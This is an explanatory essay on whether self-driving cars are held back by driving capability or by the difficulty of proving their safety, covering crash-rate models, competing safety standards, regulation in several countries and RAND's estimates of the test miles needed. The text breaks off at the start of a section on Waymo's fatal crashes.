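# What Holds Back Self-Driving Cars: Technical Capability or Proof of Safety

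## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A self-driving car can do all of the driving on some set of roads, with no human driver responsible for it. Companies in the United States and China sell taxi rides in such cars in a number of cities, but most of the world's roads have none. There are two common explanations for why the cars aren't more widespread. One is that they cannot yet drive well enough, in which case the remedy would be better engineering. The other is that in many places they already can, but nobody is able to show it in advance to the people who must give permission. In that case, better software may change very little, and the money should go into testing, statistics and audit.

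The question arose from a failed forecast. In the mid-2010s nearly every large carmaker and technology company predicted that self-driving cars would be in widespread use by 2020, as the engineer Steven Shladover recalled in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*. By 2018 the heads of Waymo (the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet), General Motors, Ford and Aurora were saying publicly that the rollout would be gradual and would start in tightly restricted places. In his article, an early account of what went wrong, Shladover blamed both the technical difficulty of perceiving a street and anticipating the people in it, and the lack of any agreed way to assure safety or decide how much of it is enough.

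### Inside an automated driving system

Engineers call the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task an *automated driving system*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling in this task, but not choosing the destination.

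*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of stages. When a cyclist ahead is riding towards a parked van, the car's sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into objects with positions and speeds, such as a moving cyclist and a stationary van. Prediction software forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds, and should rate it likely that the cyclist will swing out around the van. Planning software picks a path and a speed for the car, perhaps slowing to leave room. Control software converts that path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. An error at one stage affects the later ones, so if perception misses the cyclist, even a faultless planner will not know to leave room.

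A *learned component* is a part of this software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. Engineers used to write much of the chain by hand, but they could not write rules for every case in what the industry calls the long tail, the rare situations too numerous to list. Developers have since replaced more and more of the chain with learned components. In 2024, by Nebot and Berrio Perez's account, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network running from camera images to the car's controls. Developers commonly train such a network first to copy recorded human driving, then refine it on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, with a scoring scheme that rewards safe outcomes.

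Waymo's system keeps more structure. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one learned part that merges camera, lidar and radar data into objects, and another that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks those paths. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) describes this layer as AI-based, though the limits it enforces come from physics and traffic law. Outsiders can therefore learn less about a system's design than they might expect from the label "end-to-end", which means that the system is trained as a whole towards the final driving behaviour. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems with that label retain structured internal stages, and some also have safety filters.

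A self-driving system's internal design affects how hard it is to prove safe. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) observes that engineers can trace a failure to a particular part much more easily in a modular system. A learned component has no written rule for an assessor to read, so the assessor has to infer what it will do next from its past behaviour. The turn to learning may have improved the cars' driving while making its safety harder to prove.

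### Help from a distance

*Remote assistance* means that staff elsewhere answer a driverless car's requests for information or suggest a path, without steering it. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, describes it as guidance for situations the system cannot handle alone. BSI (2023), the British standards body, explicitly excludes immediate safety-critical interventions, so a remote worker may help a car past a confusing roadblock but is not there to prevent an imminent collision. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend, and says the car stays in control while it waits and usually resolves the situation before it needs the answer.

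According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 such staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. That ratio makes it unlikely that humans are secretly driving the fleet, but it does not show how often the cars need help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often they do, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla disclosed that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which is remote driving rather than assistance.

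The companies also assured Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but at least one did not. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a remote worker.

A driverless fleet's crash rate therefore depends on both the cars and the staff. The rate might rise if a company had fewer staff per car as its fleet grew. Outsiders cannot tell how much the rate depends on the staff unless companies disclose how often the cars request help.

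### Who has to catch the mistake

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). SAE is an engineering standards body, and regulators in many countries use its scale. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are relevant to this question.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while a human supervises and remains the driver. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, bringing the car to a safe stop if necessary, and nobody needs to be on board. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) uses a feature for heavy freeway traffic as an example of Level 3 and a feature for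 a geofenced city centre as an example of Level 4. The term "automated driving system" covers only Levels 3 to 5.

A level on the scale describes the role that the designers gave the human, not the skill of the system. It applies to the feature in use at the moment, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. A driver who falls asleep while using a Level 2 system is still the driver. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe supervised systems that drive nearly an entire urban journey without a correction. These systems are still Level 2, whereas a slow shuttle on one fixed route can be Level 4.

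Level 2 and Level 4 differ in who has to catch the system's mistakes. When a supervised car errs, an attentive human can often prevent the crash, so a good record of supervised miles reflects the human and the system together. Without a supervisor, the errors that person would have caught go uncorrected. Waymo argues that there is no substitute for *driverless miles*, meaning miles with nobody in the driver's seat, and that improving a driver-assistance system until it seems ready is a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since its rival Tesla started with driver assistance. Its point about the evidence is still valid, because a clean supervised record could come from an excellent system or from a mediocre one with vigilant supervisors.

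### The operating domain

An automated driving system's *operating domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its makers designed it to drive (the industry's term is "operational design domain"). The European Commission's definition allows for limits on geography, environment and time of day, and for the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* specifies that only a Level 5 system would have an unlimited domain.

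Whether a car can drive itself depends on the domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions in which it has to drive. Almost any competent system can drive a closed loop at walking pace in dry weather, but none today can drive every road in every season. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a car and still disagree about whether the technology works, because one is thinking of a sunny grid of wide streets and the other of a mountain pass in January.

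The system must also detect when it is leaving its domain, for example when fog rolls in mid-journey. It then has to reach what regulators call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. A car that cannot detect when it has left its domain is not safe to run unsupervised, however well it drives inside it.

### Three quantities

Once the system and domain are fixed, we can separate the two explanations with a small model that uses three numbers, all rates of some kind of crash per mile.

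- **L**, the *true rate*: the long-run frequency of such crashes. Nobody knows it.
- **A**, the *accepted rate*: the highest rate that whoever decides on deployment will tolerate. The European Commission in effect sets one when it calls a risk "unreasonable" if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.
- **U**, the *demonstrated bound*: the highest true rate still compatible with the evidence at a stated confidence, say 95 per cent.

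A *binding constraint* is the obstacle whose removal would allow more deployment even if the others remained. In the model, whoever decides will refuse more deployment until U is at or below A. If L exceeds A, the binding constraint is capability. If L is at or below A but U is above it, the binding constraint is proof. If U is at or below A, the binding constraint is something else, such as cost, law or public trust.

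Some invented cases, all with an accepted rate of 1 injury crash per million miles, show how this works. A firm in a snowy city has a true rate of 3. In a trial of 10 million miles its cars have 30 injury crashes, which puts U at about 4.1. More trial miles would bring U down towards 3 and no further. Perfect evidence would only confirm the refusal, so capability binds. (Strictly, this firm faces two obstacles in a row, because improved software would arrive without a record of its own. The model names the one that has to go first.)

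Another firm's cars have a true rate of 0.4, which is comfortably good enough, but the firm can't yet prove it. It has driven only 1.2 million miles, with no injury crashes. A system with a true rate of 2.5 would have about a one in twenty chance of matching that record over the same distance, so U is 2.5 and the regulator says no.

If the same cars instead drive 10 million miles with 4 injury crashes, U falls to about 0.92, which is below the accepted rate, and the regulator is satisfied. The cars could still fail to spread because each one costs more than its fares bring in, or because the next country's law requires a human at the wheel. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that manufacturers feared differing national rules would keep a vehicle developed for one market out of others.

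L is known only in invented examples, while a real regulator has only U and A. When U is above A, the car may be too dangerous or merely unproven, and it is hard to tell which, especially when the record is short. A long record with many crashes suggests that capability is the problem, but a short record with no crashes doesn't settle the question. A 95 per cent bound will also occasionally fall below the true rate, which can make a system look proven when it is too dangerous.

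The model has two weaknesses. The first is that L depends on driving conditions and software, so it is not a fixed property of a car. Suppose the firm with a true rate of 0.4 extends its service to stormy nights, when its rate is 15, and these make up 5 per cent of its miles. The overall rate becomes 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 15, or 1.13. The same cars with the same software are no longer good enough because the firm expanded the domain. New software also changes L, and Waymo describes a continual cycle of retraining and release. Each release is meant to lower L, but the old version drove the earlier miles, and how much they count as evidence for the new one is debatable. European type approval therefore attaches an identification number to the relevant software.

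The model's other weakness is that it uses one number for safety, which covers many behaviours. The Waymo car that passed the school bus hit nobody, so a crash rate would not count the incident, although most parents would care about it. Deaths, minor injuries and blocked fire engines each need a separate L, A and U, and a system could be proven on one, unproven on another and plainly deficient on a third. The UN's draft global rules for automated driving seem to account for this. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, notes that it prescribes no single performance metric and instead asks for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

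## Choosing the standard: how safe, compared with whom, and who must be convinced

Whoever decides on deployment has to choose an accepted rate, but there is no agreed way to choose one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions candidates ranging from matching human drivers in general to having no at-fault crashes at all, and notes that none is universally accepted.

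The accepted crash rate can determine whether capability or proof holds back the same cars with the same record. The invented firm has a true rate of 0.4 injury crashes per million miles but has demonstrated only that its rate is below about 0.92, which satisfied a regulator who accepted a rate of 1. A regulator who accepts only 0.6 has to refuse the cars even though they are safe enough, so the obstacle is proof. If the accepted rate is 0.25, the cars are too dangerous by that standard, so the obstacle is capability. People who disagree about which obstacle is holding the industry back may simply have different accepted rates in mind.

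### Safer than the average driver

The most common proposal is that self-driving cars should do less harm per mile than human drivers. Engineers call this a *positive risk balance*. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces it to a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that the state should not license automated driving unless it promises at least some reduction in harm. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, think this standard is necessary but far from sufficient.

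The average driver is a difficult standard to use, partly because death rates differ from place to place. Koopman and Widen put road deaths at about one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A car 20 per cent safer than the American average would therefore be about twice as deadly as the British average. Within Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has roughly five times the death rate per mile of the safest. A fleet that drives only on quiet streets in good weather could beat a national average without driving especially well.

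Another difference is that many human drivers have old cars without automatic emergency braking, while a robotaxi is new and has it. Koopman and Widen describe a possible "risk subsidy", in which the braking system prevents so many crashes that the total looks better than the human average even though the driving software causes some extra ones. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with it on than with it off, but still did much better than the national fleet. A fair comparison would be with human drivers in equally modern cars on the same roads.

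The average also includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Suppose, to use invented figures, that these drivers cover 5 per cent of the miles and have 40 per cent of the crashes. Everyone else then has 60 per cent of the crashes over 95 per cent of the miles, or about 0.63 times the average crash rate. A robotaxi 10 per cent safer than average has a rate of 0.9, so it would crash less often than the dangerous drivers but over 40 per cent more often than everyone else.

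### Stricter standards

Waymo has developed a benchmark called NIEON, which models a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". When another car pulls out of a side street, for example, the model estimates when a sober driver who was already watching would realise that the car was not going to wait, then simulates that driver's braking or swerving. Nobody is this attentive all the time, so the standard is harder to meet than the human average. In 2022 Waymo reported on simulations of real fatal crashes in which one party had to respond to another's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent.

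The benchmark measures only the response once a conflict has begun. A cautious driver might have slowed down before the side street and avoided the conflict. Waymo also built both the model and the system it was testing, so an outside assessor would want to check the model's reaction times before relying on the comparison.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers instead to "careful and competent human drivers". British criminal law already used almost the same phrase to define careless driving, so courts have long experience of applying it to individual acts of driving. But the phrase doesn't specify an acceptable crash rate, so an engineer who wanted one would have to derive it. The Act also requires self-driving vehicles to have an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences, which a comparison of crash rates would not measure.

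Engineering standards mostly use a different test, the *absence of unreasonable risk*. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares how the main standards define it. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context under society's moral concepts. ISO 21448 keeps that definition and extends it to cars that work as designed but whose design cannot handle the situation, for instance because a sensor's range is too short. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, leaves the author of the safety case to define "safe". None of these definitions gives an accepted rate of harm until somebody judges what is acceptable, and in practice the first person to do so usually works for the manufacturer.

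Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, also thinks that requiring a car to be without unreasonable risk sets too low a bar. He compares it to describing food as non-toxic, which is a lower standard than edible. On his reading, a car meets the requirement if it is not dangerous enough to recall.

The remaining option is a fixed rate well below the human one. Some evidence suggests that the public wants this. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people would tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept them only if they were about a hundred times as safe. Survey answers may not predict what people do when a cheap ride is available, and passengers already use robotaxis that nobody has shown to be a hundred times as safe. With a large margin, small errors in the human benchmark stop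 mattering, but the standard may keep out cars that would save lives.

### One behaviour, different verdicts

These standards can diverge widely, as they do over rolling through stop signs. Suppose a car slows to walking pace at a stop sign and continues if it detects nobody. Koopman and Widen imagine a study finding that this reduces total harm because fewer cars get hit from behind.

| Standard | Verdict on the rolling stop |
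|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Pass, since total harm falls |
| Waymo's attentive-driver model | No verdict unless a conflict arises at the junction |
| Careful and competent driver | Fail, since such a driver obeys the sign |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Depends on who judges; probably a fail |
| Fixed low crash rate | Pass, if the rate is low enough |

Something close to this happened when Tesla programmed its supervised driving software to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour and had to recall it as a safety defect. The regulator was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. Many human drivers roll through stop signs too, but according to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on safety when it looks for defects. A company with only a comparison of crash rates would therefore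 have had the wrong evidence.

### Whose risk falls and whose rises

Koopman objects to the average mainly because it can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. He and Widen imagine self-driving cars that halve total road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. The *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026), given to a US Senate committee by the head of the self-driving industry's trade association, puts American road deaths in 2024 at just over 39,000, including about 7,150 pedestrians. In Koopman and Widen's scenario, total deaths would fall to about 19,500, but pedestrian deaths would rise to about 14,300, from 18 per cent of the total to 73 per cent.

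Overall, about 19,500 fewer people would die each year. Deaths among people inside the cars would fall by even more than that, but 7,150 more pedestrians would die, none of whom had agreed to the risk. Koopman and Widen expect the public to reject such a result. It would also go against a European Commission ethics report they cite, which recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk than before.

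That recommendation is very hard to satisfy if taken literally. There are many ways to group road users, such as by age, disability, neighbourhood or means of travel. Even if a fleet were equally safe for all of them, chance alone would make some groups' records look worse. Each group also has fewer crashes than the whole population, so its demonstrated bound is higher and takes longer to bring down. A regulator who required proof for every group might never approve a fleet. It would be more workable to name a few groups in advance, such as pedestrians, cyclists and road workers, and set an accepted rate for each.

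An uneven pattern also doesn't always mean that risk has been transferred. Of 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department reported interference from robotaxis, 11 were around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen call this concerning but note that the district has some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country. To show that robotaxis were worse there, one would need to know the number of incidents per emergency call or per robotaxi mile.

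The other half of the objection concerns ordinary care. If a human driver runs a red light and kills someone, a court will not excuse the driver for having an otherwise excellent record. Koopman and Widen want to hold computer drivers to the same standard, so that the company would be negligent if its car did something a reasonably prudent person would not have done. This seems right as a rule for deciding who pays after a crash. It is less useful before launch, when the crashes have not happened and nobody has a list of the careless things the software might do. A regulator can, however, require certain behaviours in advance, such as stopping at stop signs and for school buses, whatever the average crash rate.

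### The cost of waiting

The main argument against all these extra conditions is that delay kills people. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known version of it in 2017. They compared releasing self-driving cars once the cars were 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were far safer, and early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios. The industry uses the same reasoning, and Farrah's testimony to the Senate starts from the annual death toll.

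A simplified calculation shows that the number of lives saved by releasing self-driving cars early depends partly on whether early driving speeds up their improvement. Suppose the cars could take over a tenth of American driving, which would otherwise involve about 3,900 deaths a year. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would save 390 lives a year. If the alternative is to wait five years for cars that are 90 per cent safer, and those arrive on the same date either way, early release would save 1,950 lives. If experience from early driving brings the better cars forward by a year, early release would save another 3,120, because in that year the better cars would save 3,510 lives instead of 390.

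But suppose a series of bad crashes after an early release leads governments to ban self-driving cars, so that the better cars arrive a year late. The delay leads to 3,510 additional deaths, more than the 1,950 that the early release prevented. The overall effect of early release on deaths therefore depends on whether it speeds up later improvement or provokes a backlash that delays it, and neither effect can be inferred from a crash rate.

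The argument also depends on knowing that the cars are 10 per cent safer. If the accepted rate is 1, their true rate is 0.9, and the demonstrated bound must fall in the narrow gap between the two. That takes a very long record, much longer than a car with a true rate of 0.2 would need. In practice, releasing cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers would mean releasing them before anyone could tell that they were safer.

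Waiting for cars a hundred times as safe as people could take decades, and the harm done by that delay is a strong reason not to require such a standard. It does little to justify tolerating a rolling stop, because a company can correct that with a software update. Most of Koopman's objections seem to concern problems that can be fixed quickly, and on those his position hardly conflicts with the argument against waiting. The two do conflict when a risk to pedestrians would take years of engineering to remove. In that case, it seems reasonable to let the cars run where there are few pedestrians and keep them out of crowded districts until they improve.

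### Who must agree before launch in the United States

In the United States, the manufacturer of an ordinary car certifies that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can sell it without federal approval. NHTSA writes those standards. It can also investigate cars after they go on sale, and force a recall if it finds a violation or a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

The standards cover equipment such as brakes and windows, and they do not test how a car drives. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington. Such vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance, but NHTSA called it "an independent question" whether their software would brake at the right moment. On the same day the agency withdrew AV STEP,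 a voluntary oversight programme that the previous administration had proposed. It noted that few companies were likely to join and that safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme inadequate.

A company that fits its software to a conventional car, as Waymo does, can therefore start driverless service without asking any federal agency whether the car drives safely. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, did have to ask, because its vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted it from parts of eight standards, on the legal basis that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies with all of them. Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* reported that the exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years and lets the company charge fares.

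As an unusual condition of the exemption, NHTSA will issue Operational Authorizations, which it can expand as Zoox's driving system matures. This is close to staged federal approval of the driving itself. It applies to Zoox because its vehicles lack manual controls, although that is not evidence of how well the software drives.

NHTSA has started work on a more direct test. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving vehicles and develop tests to measure them before the end of President Trump's term. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know for certain whether its vehicle passes. That is easier with a list of manoeuvres than with a crash rate, so the rule may end up checking particular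 skills and leaving overall risk to the company. For now the agency mostly acts after something has gone wrong. In May 2026, for example, it opened an investigation of the developer Avride after crashes in Texas raised doubts about how Avride's system changed lanes and responded to obstacles.

### California, Texas and Congress

States can add their own conditions, and the two states that matter most to the industry have very different rules. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, so Zoox's federal exemption did not by itself allow it to charge fares in San Francisco. To get a deployment permit, a company submits a summary of its testing and certifies that, based on the results,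 it is satisfied that the vehicles are safe for public roads. The company judges safety first, but an official sees the evidence before launch and can refuse the permit. The state can also withdraw permission later, as it did in 2023 when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

Texas required no permit for commercial driverless vehicles until a 2025 law introduced one. To get it, a company gives the state's motor vehicle department a written statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. It also supplies a plan for emergency crews dealing with a driverless vehicle. The law does not set a crash rate for the company to meet. The department's main power comes after launch, when it can suspend an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

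Congress has considered a bill, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, that would forbid a manufacturer to sell a self-driving vehicle without a safety case. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and explain how the system meets a list of competencies that includes obeying traffic law and responding to school buses. As introduced, the bill would not make the manufacturer wait for approval. NHTSA could see the safety case on request, but the core requirement does not oblige it to read one before the cars go on sale. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that the bill would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles, which could remove California's checks before any federal equivalent existed.

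A House panel advanced that bill by only 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. The BUILD America 250 Act, a large highway funding bill that covers driverless trucks, had much wider support. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) gives its committee vote as 62 to 2. Its safety case would have to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one, a more definite standard than unreasonable risk. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* notes that the manufacturer would still certify its own compliance, and that nothing would change on the road until the Department of Transportation had written the detailed rule, which it would have two years to do.

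Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) reported that the highway bill never reached a vote of the full House and that another temporary extension of the existing law was likely. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reported that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the House transportation committee, has said he will not start from scratch. The truck provisions could therefore return.

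### Approval before launch elsewhere

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to obtain government authorisation for its vehicle before deployment and to take legal responsibility for how it drives. The government planned to open the main scheme in 2026 but postponed it to late 2027, so no company has yet had to meet the Act's "careful and competent driver" standard under that scheme.

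The European Union uses type approval, in which a national authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated driving applies this to the driving system as well as the hardware. It also comes unusually close to naming an acceptable death rate, suggesting one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a quarter of the American rate that Koopman and Widen give. The figure is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. As adopted in 2022, the regulation covered only small series of up to 1,500 cars of a type per year.

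In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems that could spread this approach. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185, covering cars, buses and lorries. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that there is no unreasonable risk, using a safety case and a safety management system (the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards). UN News (2026) adds that the driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The regulation combines two of the standards described above but sets no number for either.

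Countries that use type approval can apply the UN regulation directly. The forum adopted a parallel text, called a Global Technical Regulation, for countries under a different treaty, such as the United States and China, which both supported it. Covington notes that this text has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA turns it into a domestic rule, a lengthy process that could change much of the content.

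China also requires permission in advance, but national and city governments share the decision. The industry ministry decides which vehicles may enter the market. In December 2025 it approved Level 3 cars for the first time, allowing two models to drive themselves only on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing. City governments license robotaxi services in designated areas and can enlarge those areas as they gain confidence. A Chinese company may therefore have to convince a new set of officials in each city it enters.

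European law requires proof of safety before launch, and British law will too once the main scheme opens. Chinese officials must also give permission first. California requires a permit but relies heavily on the company's own certification. In Texas, and under federal law for any car with conventional controls, the company decides whether the driving is safe enough, and the authorities intervene afterwards if they disagree. Even where an official must agree first, the law rarely sets a numerical standard, so a company with an excellent record can apply without knowing what level of safety it has to demonstrate.

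## Calculating how many miles would prove the claim

Despite its faults, the average human death rate is the accepted rate that comes up most often, so it makes a useful test case. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated several estimates of how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is no worse than that average. They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". At the time, Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

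Their benchmark is the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers changes over time, so the 2013 figure is only a convenient reference point. It was 1.73 in 1994, and Koopman and Widen's more recent figure works out to 1.35.

### Miles without a death

The calculation is simplest for a fleet that has had no deaths. If F is the probability of a death in any one mile, the probability of driving that mile without one is R = 1 − F. If each mile is independent and F stays constant, the probability of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ.

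Cars that were exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 90 per cent chance of covering 10 million miles without a death, so a clean record of that length is very weak evidence. Over 275 million miles the chance falls to 5 per cent. To find the distance for any confidence level C, set Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and take logarithms:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 0.95, the top of the fraction is about −3.00. With the human death rate, the bottom is −0.0000000109. Dividing them gives 275 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's first result. Because ln(R) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny, the miles needed for 95 per cent confidence are roughly 3 divided by the accepted rate. Equally, 3 divided by the clean miles driven gives the demonstrated bound, which is how the invented firm with 1.2 million clean miles got 2.5 injury crashes per million miles.

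The shortcut also gives the mileage needed to prove that a fleet meets some of the stricter standards. The European Commission's suggested figure, roughly one death per 300 million miles, would take about 900 million miles without a death. A standard a hundred times stricter than the human rate would take 27.5 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet could show that it matches the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles with only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

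Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that cars at or above the human rate would produce such a clean record at most one time in twenty, not that the cars have a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough.

The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because even cars safer than human drivers would often be involved in a fatal crash within that distance. Cars 20 per cent safer would have only a 9 per cent chance of covering it without a death. Cars 80 per cent safer would have about a 55 per cent chance, so a regulator who required no deaths would reject nearly half of such fleets.

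### Allowing for some deaths

A more realistic test has to allow for some deaths, and the main difficulty is then chance variation in the count. If a fleet has x deaths, the 95 per cent range extends about 1.96√x on either side of that count, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of it. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover that distance.

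That figure is the number of miles needed to measure a car's death rate precisely. A regulator who only has to decide whether the rate is below a limit needs far fewer.

Kalra and Paddock's third result comes closer to what a regulator wants. They calculate that if self-driving cars really were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion or about 11 billion miles to show that they were safer at all. The two figures assume different levels of *statistical power*, the probability that a test will detect an advantage that really exists.

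Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43. The cars just pass the test with 43 deaths, but a little bad luck could bring the total to 46, and they would fail. A company that planned its trial around 5 billion miles would therefore have only a 50 per cent chance of proving its cars safer. Raising this chance, called the power, to 80 per cent takes 11.3 billion miles, the figure in the report's summary table.

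### A large advantage takes far fewer miles

The 11 billion miles follow from the assumption that the cars are only 20 per cent safer. The required distance falls very steeply as the gap between the two rates widens.

However, Kalra and Paddock's formula can't be used to calculate how steeply the required mileage falls as cars get safer. It relies on a normal approximation that they recommend only when the expected number of failures is above 30, although they apply it to improvements of up to 90 per cent. For cars 80 per cent safer, it gives 177 million miles, which can't be right because 275 million are needed even with no deaths.

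For small numbers of deaths, the Poisson distribution gives the exact chance of each possible count when the average is known. Over about 580 million miles, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average and have a 5 per cent chance of causing two or fewer. A fleet therefore counts as safer, and passes the test, if it has at most two deaths over that distance. Cars that are 80 per cent safer would average about 1.3 deaths and pass 87 per cent of the time. A test that allows only one death would take 435 million miles, but these cars would pass it only 75 per cent of the time.

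The table gives the distance needed to demonstrate advantages of several sizes with 95 per cent confidence and at least 80 per cent power. The first two rows use Kalra and Paddock's formula because the counts there are large enough for it, and the others use the exact test.

| True advantage over human drivers | Miles needed | Deaths at the human rate over that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 billion | 557 |
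| 20% | 11 billion | 124 |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 19 |
| 80% | 580 million | 6.3 |
| 90% | 435 million | 4.7 |

Cars released as soon as they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers would fall in the first row, and their software would change many times before they had driven 51 billion miles.

For cars with a large advantage, the obstacle in 2016 was mostly fleet size. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would need about 26 years to drive 580 million miles, while Waymo's much larger fleet drove more than 220 million in the eighteen months to June 2026. But Waymo was already running a commercial service. Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a company could gather the evidence *before* releasing its cars to the public. They still seem to be right that it could not, because a company that has to prove its cars' death rate before release won't have a large enough fleet to do so.

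### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, close to the distance in RAND's first result. Judging its record on deaths requires comparing it with the death rate for human driving on the kind of streets Waymo uses.

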